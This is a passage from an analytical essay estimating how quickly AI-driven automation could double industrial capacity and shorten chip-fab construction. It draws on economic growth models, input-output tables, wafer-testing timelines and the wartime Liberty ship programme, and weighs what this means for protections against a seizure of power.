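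The threefold gain from management seems too high. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, gives a much smaller estimate in the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He finds that the best American plants get about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant, and that AI could probably close only about a third of that gap. By his method, a typical manufacturing industry would gain about 12 percent. The two estimates may measure slightly different kinds of productivity, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

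If AI enabled American crews to build a fab as fast as Taiwanese crews do, it would save up to 11 months, by Exyte's figures. But Taiwanese crews work around the clock, and matching that would require more workers as well as better instructions.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. Using two methods, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would take about a year to double at first.

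Forethought estimates how fast factories could build more factories, based on the value they produce. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital it used. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would double in about two years. Forethought assumes that AI management would make the equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. The calculation omits the cost of labor, but Forethought expects the gain from running day and night to outweigh it.

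The other estimate is based on how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as productively as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building new factories within weeks. Allowing for slower construction raises the estimated doubling time to one to two years, and removing the cost of human engineers lowers it to about one year.

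Both methods measure production in dollars, so they count goods such as bread that can't be used to build a factory. To know how fast factories can produce more factories, we need to know which industries make the parts and what those industries need in turn.

### What the input-output tables add

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculated the fastest rate at which American industry as a whole could grow if it reinvested everything. He started with the 2017 input-output tables, which are government records of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore an aluminum smelter needs. He then added data on the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out.

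A growth rate of *g* per year gives a doubling time of ln(2) ÷ *g*. The table shows Binder's results for factories that run around the clock with normal downtime. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 12 months |
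| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Consumption by people | 0.32 | 26 months |

The assumption of free labor matters little. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as in the second row, the doubling time would rise only from 11 months to 18. The main constraint is how quickly existing machines and buildings can produce more of them.

Delays matter more, and Binder assumes they average six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders spend money gradually, he counts only about half the construction time as delay, so a six-month delay corresponds to about a year of construction.

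Fabs and large gas plants take longer than that, even without queues. But even when Binder assumes average delays of two years for structures and half a year for equipment, the growth rate falls only from 0.79 to 0.46, which gives a doubling time of 18 months.

An economy can double faster than it can finish a factory because it keeps starting more of them. Suppose each dollar of capital makes *k* dollars of new capital a year, and the new capital starts working after a delay of *T* years. Then the growth rate *g* satisfies

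g = k × e^(−gT)

With a *k* of 0.79 and a two-year construction delay, *g* is 0.37 and the economy doubles every 22 months. If AI makes the factories twice as productive, the doubling time falls only to 15 months. Without the delay, it would halve, so construction delays matter more as everything else speeds up.

The buffer claim depends more on the first few years than on the eventual growth rate. An actor who orders a fab today gets no chips from it until it is finished, however many other fabs are under construction. The economy would also start with too few machine tools, because it now makes mostly consumer goods and services. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects electricity generation to take about four years to double after full automation becomes possible, and another two years to double again.

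So even in this very optimistic model, AI adds only moderately to the power supply for several years. Those years begin only when AI can do all the work people do, and Binder says current systems are not close to that.

The third part of the series gets a doubling time of four to eight months by assuming that factories change how they produce things. Automated plants wouldn't need offices, and they could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. They could also return to methods from as early as 1947, which needed more workers and fewer machines. Some of this is speculative. Binder's upper estimates for cheaper equipment come from the AI model Claude, not from measurements.

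Binder's delay estimates exclude time spent waiting in a queue. He puts the manufacturing time of a power transformer at three months, far less than the wait American buyers face. He also assumes that AI cuts the processing time for an advanced wafer from 90 days to about 30. If that assumption is wrong, it would affect fabs much more than the average factory.

Some readers of Binder's first part doubted that it shows much about advanced chips. One thought leading-edge chip production could easily be what limits growth, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the capital the economy would need, so the economy could make up for long lead times by building more capacity. But he hadn't investigated this in detail, and admitted that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of the larger industries in his analysis.

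The objection is serious. American factories did not assemble complete EUV machines in 2017, so the tables don't list the inputs for making one separately. Chipmaking tools are treated much like other machinery, on the assumption that doubling the inputs doubles the output. That is probably true of a smelter, but it is doubtful for ASML.

If such growth did happen, it would weaken another protection against a seizure of power. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and Binder argues this dependence helps keep rulers accountable. A ruler with automated factories could manage without most citizens. Binder calculates that a two-year head start would mean four times the production if output doubles every year. At the 26-month doubling time in the table, it would mean almost twice as much.

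None of this shows how likely full automation is. Someone who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum likewise wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### What limits a faster fab

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to explosive growth, including production bottlenecks. This objection seems strongest for advanced chips. Leading fabs already move wafers between machines automatically, so robots would replace few workers on the production line and would help more with construction and repairs. The remaining obstacles are the supply of tools, the need to learn from real wafers, and the time materials and tests take.

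ASML's output of a few dozen EUV machines a year is mostly a limit of present practice. A second factory for the machines, or for the Zeiss mirrors inside them, is physically possible. But each new factory needs specialized equipment that someone has to make first, so expansion can require several successive rounds of building. Polishing and measuring the mirrors and assembling and testing the machines also take time.

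Better planning could help suppliers expand together. But Davidson and colleagues point out that chip research depends on specialized knowledge, which experts pass on to apprentices and AI companies can't easily get as training data. An AI might have to work alongside ASML's engineers for some time before it could replace them. This would be a particular problem for any actor that ASML refuses to supply.

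Part of the time it takes to learn from wafers is physical, because engineers still have to test changes on real ones. A chip goes through so many steps that a small change early on can cause a defect much later, and simulations don't predict all of these interactions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new process needs six rounds of tests, each with 90 days of wafer processing and 30 days of analysis.

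| What AI changes | Time for all rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months |
| Cuts the analysis to one day | 18 months |
| Also halves the number of rounds | 9 months |
| Also cuts wafer processing to 30 days | 3 months |

Faster analysis saves only a quarter of the time. AI would help much more if it chose experiments well enough to need fewer of them, but nobody knows how many a superhuman engineer would need.

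Wafers spend part of the 90 days waiting for busy machines between steps. Fabs already let urgent wafers skip ahead. A new fab with little to produce could rush all its test wafers through, but the queues would return at full production. The steps themselves also take time, because gases have to react, layers have to grow, and the lithography tool has to print many layers in order.

Curing concrete is a much weaker obstacle. It might add weeks to a schedule, but it can't explain why construction takes years. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, but crews can work on other parts of the site in the meantime. They can also use mixes that harden faster, or bring in parts already cured elsewhere. Binder allows two weeks for curing precast concrete, and that time can overlap with site preparation.

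Manufacturers test reliability by running chips hot and at high voltage, often for 1,000 hours (about six weeks), to find faults that would normally take years to appear. AI can't learn how a new material ages without letting it age. But an actor in a hurry can install the chips while the tests continue and accept that more of them will fail. The tests mainly protect customers who want reliable chips, and a regime may care less about reliability.

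AI could therefore help a newcomer more than it helps TSMC. TSMC already knows how to run its processes, so a large part of its remaining lead time is physical work. A newcomer would spend most of its five to seven years learning, which better experiments could shorten. But the newcomer would still need the tools, and if it couldn't buy EUV machines, AI would first have to help it invent its own.

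### What the Liberty ships show

Wartime production shows how much a government can speed up building without AI. During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, a simple type of cargo ship. The first, the Patrick Henry, took 244 days to build in 1941. The average build time eventually fell to about 42 days.

Workers launched one ship, the Robert E. Peary, less than five days after laying its keel in November 1942. This was a publicity stunt for which the yard had prepared large sections in advance, so the 42-day average is better evidence.

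Building time fell almost sixfold. The government gave the yards steel and guaranteed orders, while the yards used one standard design, worked several shifts, welded large sections together away from the slipway, and improved with practice. Priority must therefore have accounted for only part of the improvement.

The designers also avoided a turbine shortage by using an old-fashioned steam engine, because the navy needed the available turbines for warships. Data center developers now do something similar when they buy piston engines to avoid the queue for gas turbines. Building the ships so quickly also led to many cracked hulls, and a few ships broke in two.

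Fab builders get much less practice than shipbuilders did. American yards built thousands of nearly identical ships in about four years. VerWey's data show only about 20 greenfield fabs a year worldwide, for many different kinds of chips. Shipyards could find and fix many mistakes within days, while engineers at a fab may wait months to see whether a change worked.

Suppose AI and wartime priority together cut the construction time of a Taiwanese fab about sixfold, the same factor as for the Liberty ships. Construction would fall from 13 months to a little over two. If installing the tools and reaching volume production still took the 9 to 12 months that TSMC plans in Arizona, the total would be 11 to 14 months, about half of the 22 to 25 months it would otherwise take. This assumes the owner already has the design and the tools ready. AI would have to speed up the later steps as well to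 shorten the total much further.

### Actual savings so far

None of the estimates above is based on measurements of how much AI has shortened construction, permitting or chip design. The building records of 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question either. Prefabrication, standard designs and builders' experience could explain the shorter data center builds that SynMax found without AI having helped. Epoch AI's rule for lead times describes projects that people planned and built.

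AI might save time on permits by preparing applications faster, but it can't shorten a public comment period or force an official to sign. A faster application also hardly matters to someone who can waive the permit.

Faster chip design could give an actor better chips within months, because existing fabs can make them. It would not let those fabs process more wafers or shorten the time it takes to build new ones.

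Future fabs could provide clearer evidence. If a later Arizona fab with the same process and equally urgent customers took only three or four months from moving in tools to volume production, that would be much faster than TSMC plans for its second fab there. AI would be a plausible explanation, but so would TSMC's growing experience in Arizona.
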